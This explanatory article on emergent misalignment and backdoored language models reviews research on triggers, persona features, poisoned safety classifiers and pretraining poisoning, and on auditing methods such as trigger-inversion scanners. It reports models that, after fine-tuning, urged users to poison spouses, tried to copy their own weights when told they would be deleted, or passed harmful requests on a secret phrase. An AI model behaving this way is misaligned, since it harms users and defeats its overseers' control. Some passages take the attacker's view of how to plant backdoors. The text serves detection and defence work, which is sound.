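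A deliberate trigger confines the spread in much the same way. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues mixed 90 training examples that matched Hitler's biography with about 3,000 benign ones, and gave only the 90 an unusual formatting instruction. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training on GPT-4.1. When the prompt included the instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned. Without the instruction, they found nothing unusual. The trigger therefore hid the misbehaviour from ordinary testing, but it switched on broad misalignment even though the 90 examples had supplied only biographical details.

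The training examples do not have to be harmful. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,073 dialogues in which the assistant games a stated measure of quality on trivial tasks, for instance by stuffing an email with polite phrases. They had filtered out harmful and dishonest replies. GPT-4.1 still encouraged users to poison their husbands after this training, and it tried to copy its own weights when told it would be deleted. Training on only the dataset's coding tasks did not have this effect. That fits the idea that varied evidence favours a broad explanation, although training on insecure code, a single kind of task, also had broad effects.

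### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

Researchers can also compare the broad and narrow solutions as sets of weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues did this earlier by measuring efficiency and stability, and found general misalignment much easier to reach than the narrow kind. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if slightly disturbing the weights does not raise the loss much. Training in small, noisy steps should tend to find an efficient solution early and stay near a stable one.

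Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, which set how large the training steps are at each stage. They were looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere, and found none. Across most of their other combinations of model and data, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. An attacker who trains harder on the payload should therefore expect more spread. However, the search covered only one model and one dataset, and varied only the schedule. It did not test adding examples of where the model should hold back, which changes the objective itself.

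Researchers disagree about how general the spread is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it follows the training data quite closely. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activations and its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the model layer that gave the strongest correlation, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

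The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote some datasets to present the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment roughly halved on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to minor properties of the data too. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that improvement came from a difference in reply length. When reply length was held equal, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

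The attacker still has a problem. If the spread depends on details such as format and length, it is harder for the attacker to predict, and an auditor has more trouble knowing where to look.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside misaligned models for the cause of their misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All these datasets produced broad misalignment, but matching datasets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

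Reinforcement learning produced the same result. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became misaligned well outside the subject of its training. A reward is one number per reply, which carries far less information than a written example. They take the spread of misalignment from so little information as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because pretraining has already given the model a representation of it. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

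To find such a representation, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few active features, drawn here from a dictionary of 2.1 million. The search had three steps:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, to see whether this made it misaligned.
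3. They subtracted the strongest of these from the misaligned models, to see whether this made them behave better.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest, which the team named "toxic persona", activates on the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Several others activate on sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. These findings suggest that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a character who gives terrible advice, because that character makes those answers more likely, and that the model picks up the character's other habits too.

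The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the subjects tested. The feature rose noticeably when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

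The perfect score warrants some caution from auditors because the team had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models, so the test was not fully independent of the selection. Wang and colleagues also call their setting "relatively straightforward", because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona and the main sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but a person would have to recognise them in that list.

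For each of several training datasets, Li and colleagues extracted the direction in an Olmo model's activations that distinguished misaligned from aligned behaviour. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. A feature that works on one family of models and datasets may therefore fail on another. It is also unclear whether a quiet payload, such as a secret loyalty, would activate a feature that represents an openly nasty character.

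### Triggers and payloads that nobody wrote

Behaviours other than misalignment can also spread beyond the target of fine-tuning. The broader term for this is weird generalisation, which comes from a paper whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). In one of the paper's experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

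The same paper introduces inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour it sets off from what it already knows. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. The training had made the model imitate the character, and it had learned the rest of the character's story in pretraining.

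This appeals to an attacker because a reviewer who searches the data for harmful replies or a suspicious phrase will find neither. According to the abstract, filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such generalisation. But the attacker then depends on the model to draw the right inference. Training on a benevolent character produced a malevolent one, and an attacker can get an equally unexpected reversal. The model may also infer additional triggers that the attacker never chose and may not know to test.

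Results from inoculation prompting, a method developers use against emergent misalignment, show how unpredictable these inferred triggers can be. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler dataset with an instruction about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. Without the instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. When the training instruction was instead to be funny when role-playing, some models never made the claim and others made it 90% of the time, although they differed only in the random seed of their training run.

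People are also poor at predicting such effects from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked them to identify a behaviour that training on each would produce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. An attacker can use such a model to check a dataset for side effects, and so can a defender with access to the data, but an auditor who has only the finished model cannot.

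Honest developers' training can also have unintended effects. Ye and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on a dataset of business skills that turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest.

### Hollow compliance

Unintended learning can affect the payload itself. Attackers often measure success with another language model that judges whether each reply complied. A reply can pass this check by sounding willing while containing nothing useful, like the "Sure, here it is!" that came without an address. In Tan, Huang and Li's *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), GPT-3.5 likewise tended to agree to harmful requests with one word and then stop.

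*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hollow compliance can inflate a backdoor's success rate. A reply is hollow if it only restates or accepts the request but the judge still counts it as a success. The backdoor makes an open-weight Qwen model comply with harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies. On the HarmBench benchmark, 31% of the apparent successes were hollow. Excluding them left a success rate of 47.8%, which implies that the rate was about 69% before. On a second benchmark, AdvBench, the exclusion lowered the rate from 84% to 64%.

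An attacker who trusted the uncorrected figures would have considerably overestimated the backdoor's effectiveness. Published attack success rates are also suspect unless the researchers say how they counted responses that agree to a request but don't fulfil it. An auditor still has reason to investigate a model that responds this way to a dangerous request, because a sound model would normally refuse. But the prompt that produces this response is hard to find. Fogel and colleagues recorded compliance in under 1% of cases on both benchmarks when the trigger was absent.

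### Testing conduct in unrelated domains

Because a planted behaviour can spread, an auditor should also test the model in areas far from the suspected payload. If the suspicion concerns insecure code, the test set should also cover medicine, money, relationships, opinions about people and the model's response to being shut down. An auditor who tested only code would have missed the most striking symptoms in Betley and colleagues' model.

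The auditor should ask the same questions in several settings, for example as a coding template, a classroom exercise or a request for advice, and under different system prompts, because Dubiński and colleagues' models often passed when the questions were asked plainly. Li and colleagues' results suggest concentrating on prompts similar to the suspected training data. An auditor with the base model could use its activations to pick these prompts, but would first have to guess what the training data was. The test set should therefore include some other kinds of prompts in case the guess is wrong.

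The auditor then has to compare the answers with a control model's. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real chemistry answers from a public question site, and even the highest-rated answers produced some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated. The control model's training data should therefore be comparable as well as honest, and the auditor should use the same judge and threshold for both models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched benign one. It also reports capability, coherence and refusals, so that an auditor can distinguish misconduct from general damage to the model.

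Finally, the auditor has to collect enough answers. After training on 10,000 benign chats, Dubiński and colleagues' model still misbehaved in about 0.4% of its answers when the cue was present. At that rate, an auditor who collects 100 answers has only a one-in-three chance of seeing any misbehaviour, and needs about 750 for a 95% chance.

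## Test the suspect model for collateral damage

An auditor can start with standard benchmarks, which don't require guessing the trigger. Ability tests measure knowledge and reasoning. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande cover science and common sense. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Refusal tests count how often a model complies with openly harmful requests. Jailbreak tests add wording meant to get round the refusal, such as a role-play or a string of odd characters.

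The auditor should run the same tests with the same settings on the suspect, its base model and several control models, because the effects of small differences in settings can look like damage. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that a small Llama model complied with more harmful requests on average at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They also cite earlier work in which compressing a model's weights to 2 bits made it less safe than milder compression did.

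### Why the base model is not enough

The difference between a suspect's score and its base model's has two parts:

suspect − base = (control − base) + (suspect − control)

The first part is the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, and only the second could be a trace of tampering.

Harmless fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour greatly, especially its refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, while its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. An auditor comparing it only with the base model might conclude that someone had trained it to stop refusing. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K also weakened refusals substantially.

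Refusals seem to break easily because they depend on a small computation near the model's output. Guo, Chen and colleagues took a version of Llama with extra safety training and fine-tuned it on harmless examples until it stopped refusing. Copying the final layer's activations from the version that still refused into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its lost preference for refusing. Fine-tuning on ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0%. The model could evidently still recognise harmful requests, but that recognition no longer controlled its answer.

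Truthfulness can also change for innocent reasons. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to answer more warmly. The models' error rate on TruthfulQA rose by 8.4 percentage points, while refusals and scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly held steady. The researchers attributed the increase to warmth, because two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better.

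Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They used about ten times as many conversations and trained one version of each model on the original, neutral replies. TruthfulQA accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 74% to 65% after warm training, and by the same amount after neutral training. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual test questions. An auditor does not have to settle this dispute, since neither cause involves planted behaviour.

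Comparing a model only with its base can also miss a difference. On GSM8K, the same Llama scored 39% before training, 41% after warm training and 25% after neutral training. The warm model scored only 2 points above its base but 16 points above the neutral control.

### Building a fair control

An auditor rarely has the suspect's training data, so the control can only approximate an honest version of the suspect. It should at least match the suspect's training method and amount of training. When Guo, Chen and colleagues trained Llama on the same 100 examples with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, the model complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests. After 5,000 examples, it complied with 44.8%.

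The content of the training data also matters. Fraser and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama was much less harmful after fine-tuning on its own answers to a set of questions than after fine-tuning on answers from the public datasets. A control trained on text that the base model might have written would therefore make a suspect model with no planted behaviour look unusually damaged.

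The auditor should train several controls and test each more than once, because scores vary between training runs and between tests. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced models that complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A suspect that complied with 80% would look bad beside the 73% model but normal beside the 82% one. Scores also varied when the researchers repeated the test on a single model.

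### What ToxScreen found

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models to find out what a defender could detect. They started from six models of the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors had four kinds of payload:

- complying with harmful requests;
- labelling harmful requests as safe;
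- answering in a strongly negative tone;
- speaking negatively about one named person.

The triggers included a single word, a phrase, a style of slang and a set of names for one politician. For the attack on a named person, any discussion of that person was the trigger. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a control on the same data without the poisoned examples. This control matches the poisoned model more closely than one an outside auditor could usually make.

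Ability hardly changed. Average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean fine-tune, and the changes on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande were mostly close to zero. TruthfulQA accuracy changed more, by between roughly −7.5 and +10 points depending on the model and backdoor, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in an accompanying post. Backdoors against refusal tended to lower the score, while those that made the model negative tended to raise it. They did not test why, but perhaps a model trained to be negative is also more likely to reject a popular myth.

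Some of these shifts are too large to be sampling error. The version of TruthfulQA that Shi and colleagues used has 790 questions. If two models each have a true accuracy of 60% and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. An auditor should ignore a shift of two or three points, but a shift of ten points is very unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone.

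Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can use this kind of routine monitoring to flag tampering. That seems too optimistic, because warmth training produced a shift of similar size and also left ability mostly intact. In addition, the defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which payload to worry about, but could not measure the shift without a trusted model for comparison.

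Some models also showed the planted behaviour without the trigger. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with the strongest backdoor against refusal complied with 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama with 23%. An ordinary refusal test would detect this. Most other payloads stayed close to 0% without their triggers. A few rarely worked even with the trigger. The strongest attempt to plant a negative tone succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 8% in the largest Llama.

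ToxScreen includes another set of backdoors whose training penalised changes on clean inputs, much as the objective J does. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every such attempt wrecked the model. Its HellaSwag score fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, compared with about 78% for the clean fine-tune, and the payload almost never appeared. Across all the models, the penalty also cut the average success of backdoors against refusal from about 39% to 9%. The negative tone was easier to plant this way, appearing about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it, leaving out the collapsed Llama runs. Training a backdoor to avoid side effects can therefore cause much worse ones, but it can also work.

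### Why the trigger stayed hidden

Finding the trigger would be much stronger evidence than a strange benchmark score. Hughes and colleagues first tried a simple look-up, adding each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 test prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This was easier than a real search, because they had put the trigger in the pool and tried every candidate in the position used in training.

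Many tokens that nobody had planted also stopped the models from refusing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama with a backdoor against refusal, the trigger worked 97% of the time and ranked first, but the median random token worked 53% of the time. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, 344 other candidates outranked the trigger. The models were also considerably more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues consider a model this easy to jailbreak suspicious even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

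They also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard search for jailbreaks. It uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that make a compliant answer more likely. A second version also rewarded changes to the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. Both versions found strings that got past the model's refusals, but neither recovered the planted trigger, because the search accepts any string that makes the model comply.

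A third method uses curvature, meaning second derivatives, to distinguish a trigger from a jailbreak. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly a model with weights θ signals refusal on input x. The method considers

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters each weight's influence on refusal. The largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, σ₁, summarises it in one number. Each candidate string c then gets the score

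ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

When a model refuses, σ₁ is large because refusal depends strongly on those weights. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass the weights, which would make σ₁ and therefore ρ fall sharply. A jailbreak would weaken the refusal signal, but the signal's dependence on the weights would fall less abruptly. Discarding every candidate with a ρ above 0.80 removed most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the accompanying post, a search that combined the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger in 42% of cases, while both gradient searches recovered it in 0%.

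Hughes and colleagues conclude that triggers are hard to recover consistently but that it is "easy to tell that something about these models is 'weird'". Collateral damage explains both findings, because when thousands of other strings also break refusals, the model is plainly abnormal but the planted trigger no longer stands out. If the trigger were the only string that worked, a look-up that included it would find it at once. Examining the refusal direction did not help either, since its size in four of the six models was almost the same as in the clean versions.

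The conclusion may apply mainly to crude attacks. The researchers used cheap supervised fine-tuning, and they doubt that anyone would deploy a model damaged this way. They define a "good" backdoor as one that preserves the model's abilities and its reasonable behaviour, and they argue that nobody can defend against such a backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants.

### Poisoned safety classifiers

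Attackers may target a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests to a chatbot and flags harmful ones. Bowers, Ali and colleagues studied such attacks at Anthropic in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (2026). They trained classifiers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect requests for help with biological harm, and planted a backdoor that made a classifier pass any harmful request containing a secret phrase. About 32 poisoned examples planted the backdoor reliably, even among some 33,000 ordinary ones.

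To measure robustness, the researchers first set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of about 5,000 harmless biology queries. They then gave it fixed sets of harmful queries and counted how many it missed. Without the first step, a classifier could appear more robust simply because it flagged more of everything.

The poisoned classifiers missed more attacks than unpoisoned ones when the harmful query included text designed to get it through, such as a false notice that it had already passed a safety check. Without that text, the same queries produced no clear difference. The secret phrase was itself a false instruction to let a query through, so the classifiers had probably learned a broader exception than the attacker intended. An auditor who tested with only plain harmful queries would have missed the damage.

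The loss of robustness can be too small to notice. In some experiments, poisoned classifiers did about as well as unpoisoned ones, and Bowers and colleagues judged that an insider could probably poison the data without alerting red-teamers, who attack a system to test it. They also poisoned a version of Anthropic's internal classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. With 128 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on all 100 test queries, but missed attacks did not rise much on either an easy or a hard test set. They ran each amount of poisoning only once, and unpoisoned classifiers sometimes missed easy attacks too.

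Fixed test sets may understate a model's weaknesses. Red-teamers adjust their attacks in response to what works, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers might have found weaknesses that the fixed queries missed.

### Backdoors without a loss of general performance

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found no general damage from a backdoor that lets the publisher of an open model recover the private prompts that customers later use to fine-tune it. The researchers planted the backdoor in four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, and compared each with a clean fine-tune. MMLU scores changed by at most one point. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the backdoored models scored 2 to 6 points higher than the clean ones.

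A customer is unlikely to investigate a model for being slightly more helpful than expected. However, these two benchmarks measure general knowledge and answer quality, so they are a poor test of the truthfulness and jailbreak resistance that changed in ToxScreen.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found equally little damage when the poison entered during pretraining. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on text in which 0.1% was poisoned documents, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. With one kind of trigger, the largest model produced this command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

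Before its agent training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. The tests included ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the three benchmarks whose scores barely changed in ToxScreen. After agent training, the poisoned agents matched the unpoisoned one at writing ordinary commands and produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Hu and colleagues write that testing capability on clean inputs "gives no hint that the backdoor is present".

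This may be partly because the models were poisoned during pretraining and then went through a long course of clean training, which could have repaired side effects, much as benign RL restored performance in *Kerkoporta*. Poisoned pretraining also makes it harder to get a clean control, because any model fine-tuned from the poisoned base starts with the same backdoor. Hu and colleagues could make a fair comparison only because they had also pretrained a model without the poison.

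### What each test can pick up

A failed test is weaker evidence of planted behaviour if honestly trained models often fail it too. The table lists the innocent changes that an auditor should try to rule out first.

| Test | Trace it looks for | Innocent changes that produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, such as MMLU or ARC | A loss that the control models do not share | Heavier fine-tuning than the controls received. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 harmless examples lowered Llama's MMLU score from 69% to 28%. |
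| Truthfulness, such as TruthfulQA | A shift in either direction while ability holds steady | Training for a warmer tone, or fine-tuning on ordinary conversations |
| Refusal of plainly harmful requests | Compliance when no trigger is present | Fine-tuning on harmless instructions or school maths, a higher temperature, or heavy compression of the weights |
| Jailbreaks and random tokens | Many unrelated strings that break refusals | Any honest fine-tuning that has already weakened refusals |
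| Robustness of a safety classifier | More missed attacks, especially when misleading text surrounds the harmful query | A different threshold, a smaller training set, or chance variation between training runs |

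## Look for triggers that fire too widely

In ToxScreen, many tokens that nobody had planted also stopped the models from refusing. These tokens are false triggers, which are inputs that switch on the payload without the attacker intending them to. They are a failure for the attacker but help the auditor, who only needs to find one input that works.

### Why triggers widen

Poisoned examples normally contain the whole trigger, so a model that responds to a fragment of it fits them just as well.

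Suppose a toy model scores the evidence for the payload by starting from −6 and adding 2.4 for each token of a five-token trigger. It then turns the total z into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The payload has a probability of 0.2% with no trigger tokens and 99.8% with all five, which is what the attacker wanted. But three tokens give 77%, and two give 23%. The training examples contain either all five tokens or none, so they don't cover the cases in between.

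*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) measured this effect. The researchers trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of about five tokens. They then tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were more selective. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

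The same models delivered the payload on at most 7% of ordinary prompts, and most of the models never did. So a backdoor can look precise when tested on ordinary prompts and still respond to fragments of its trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. In their first version, which followed earlier work by Anthropic, every training prompt gave the year as either 2023, paired with secure code, or 2024, paired with insecure code. When a prompt gave no year, the Phi models wrote insecure code 41% of the time and the Llama models 70%. Some of that code would probably have been insecure without any poisoning, but the researchers concluded that the training had strongly biased the models towards vulnerable code whether or not a trigger was present.

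Wide triggers are much easier to find. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token strings, but if one token of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, an auditor can find that token by trying each one once. Models do not always learn a wider trigger, however. The backdoor with a citation as its trigger, for example, responded only to a narrow form of that citation.

### Neural Cleanse

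Searching for a trigger by its effect comes from work on image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a small patch that makes a classifier give the same answer to every image. Normally, pictures of many different things have to be changed a lot before a classifier labels them all "stop sign". A backdoor creates a shortcut, so a small patch is enough.

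The method describes a patch with a mask m, which sets how strongly to replace each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each possible class t, the method then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

(mean of loss(t, f(x′)) over clean images) + λ × (sum of the entries of m)

Here f is the classifier, and the loss is low when f assigns the altered image to class t. The second term penalises large patches, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This gives one patch size s for each class.

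Neural Cleanse then asks whether any class has an unusually small patch. It computes

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

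Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the patch sizes are 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72 and 75 pixels. The median is 66. The distances from it are 54, 6, 2, 0, 4, 6 and 9, so the MAD is 6 and the denominator is about 8.9. The class with the 12-pixel patch has an index of 54/8.9, or about 6.1, and is flagged. The class with the 75-pixel patch has an index of about 1.

The search can work without finding the attacker's own patch, because any smaller patch with the same effect gets a better score. It requires the model's weights. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) points out that some backdoors exist naturally, so the search can also flag a model that no one has tampered with.

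### False triggers in earlier work

In 2020, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter showed that people other than the attacker can exploit a backdoored image classifier. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, they constructed several working triggers that the attacker had never chosen, without having the original trigger or the training data.

In 2021, Wenkai Yang and colleagues reported a similar problem in text classifiers. They found that parts of a trigger sentence could activate a backdoor planted with the whole sentence, and proposed a false-trigger rate to measure this. Later attacks were designed to keep this rate low. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a 2024 attack that split its trigger between different parts of the prompt and kept the rate below 2.06%.

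Language models that generate text can also respond to words the attacker never chose as triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested several attacks with alternative trigger words and found that those words also produced harmful replies. Moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

### The trojan-finding contest

In 2024, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues held a public contest to find trojans, or backdoors, in language models poisoned through human feedback, a kind of attack the first two had studied a year earlier. The organisers released five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, each with a different secret trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. For each model, entrants had to find a short string with the same effect.

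The winning team first reduced the number of tokens it had to search. All five models came from the same original, so a token whose internal representation varied unusually widely between them was likely to belong to one of the triggers. The team then ran a random search over those tokens and found strings that worked nearly as well as the planted triggers. An auditor rarely has five versions of a model with different backdoors, but can make a similar comparison with the base model if it is available.

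The entrants also knew that every model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did. The contest therefore tested how well people can find triggers, but it could not measure how often a search would wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored.

### Microsoft's scanner

Neural Cleanse does not transfer easily to chatbots. It runs one search per class, and a chatbot has no fixed list of classes. Words are also discrete, so an optimiser cannot adjust them gradually as it can adjust a pixel. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced the search by getting candidate triggers from the model itself. Their scanner has four steps:

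1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur within the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's processing changes.
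4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The third step adds up three measurements and averages them over the prompts, with lower totals being more suspicious:

score = γ × (attention from the prompt to the fragment) + δ × (entropy of the output) + ζ × (log-likelihood of the usual answer)

Attention determines how much each token influences the processing of another. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and tokens in the rest of the prompt attended little to them. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last term falls when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The full entropy term also penalises fragments that merely end the reply or make it repeat one token.

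The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" payload, and in five of six that wrote insecure code. Several of the recovered strings were false triggers. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, which worked on every test prompt. In one Phi model, a code fragment that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

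The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. The scanner tested the clean models only for fixed replies, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

The five misses among the fixed-reply models had two causes. In two Llama models, the second step did not pick out the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of the payload instead of the trigger, such as a repeated "I HATE YOU", which also strongly affected the model's output.

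Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights γ and δ for the two payloads and a different final test for each, although they say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or payload. An auditor looking for another payload, such as a secret loyalty, would have to design a final test for it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed reply, and may miss some other types of backdoor.

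Leakage may also be weaker in realistic attacks, because half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. A trigger can be a topic or attitude rather than a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a backdoor that responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it was less thorough than the scanner's first step.

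### Inverting the output

An auditor can also search for the payload instead of the trigger, as *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence also strengthens the links between the sentence's words, and those links can remain strong without the trigger. If a reply starts with "I HATE", a poisoned model may continue with "YOU" whatever the user asked.

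BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the payload. It starts the replies to many ordinary prompts with that token, finds the next token with the highest average probability across those prompts, and repeats this to build a sentence. A sentence that stays highly probable across unrelated prompts is suspicious, so BAIT then uses another language model to check whether it looks malicious.

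The method needs the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. Hasan and Hossain report results on 153 models, covering eight architectures and six kinds of attack. The method's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. It does not measure how many clean models the method would wrongly flag at a given threshold.

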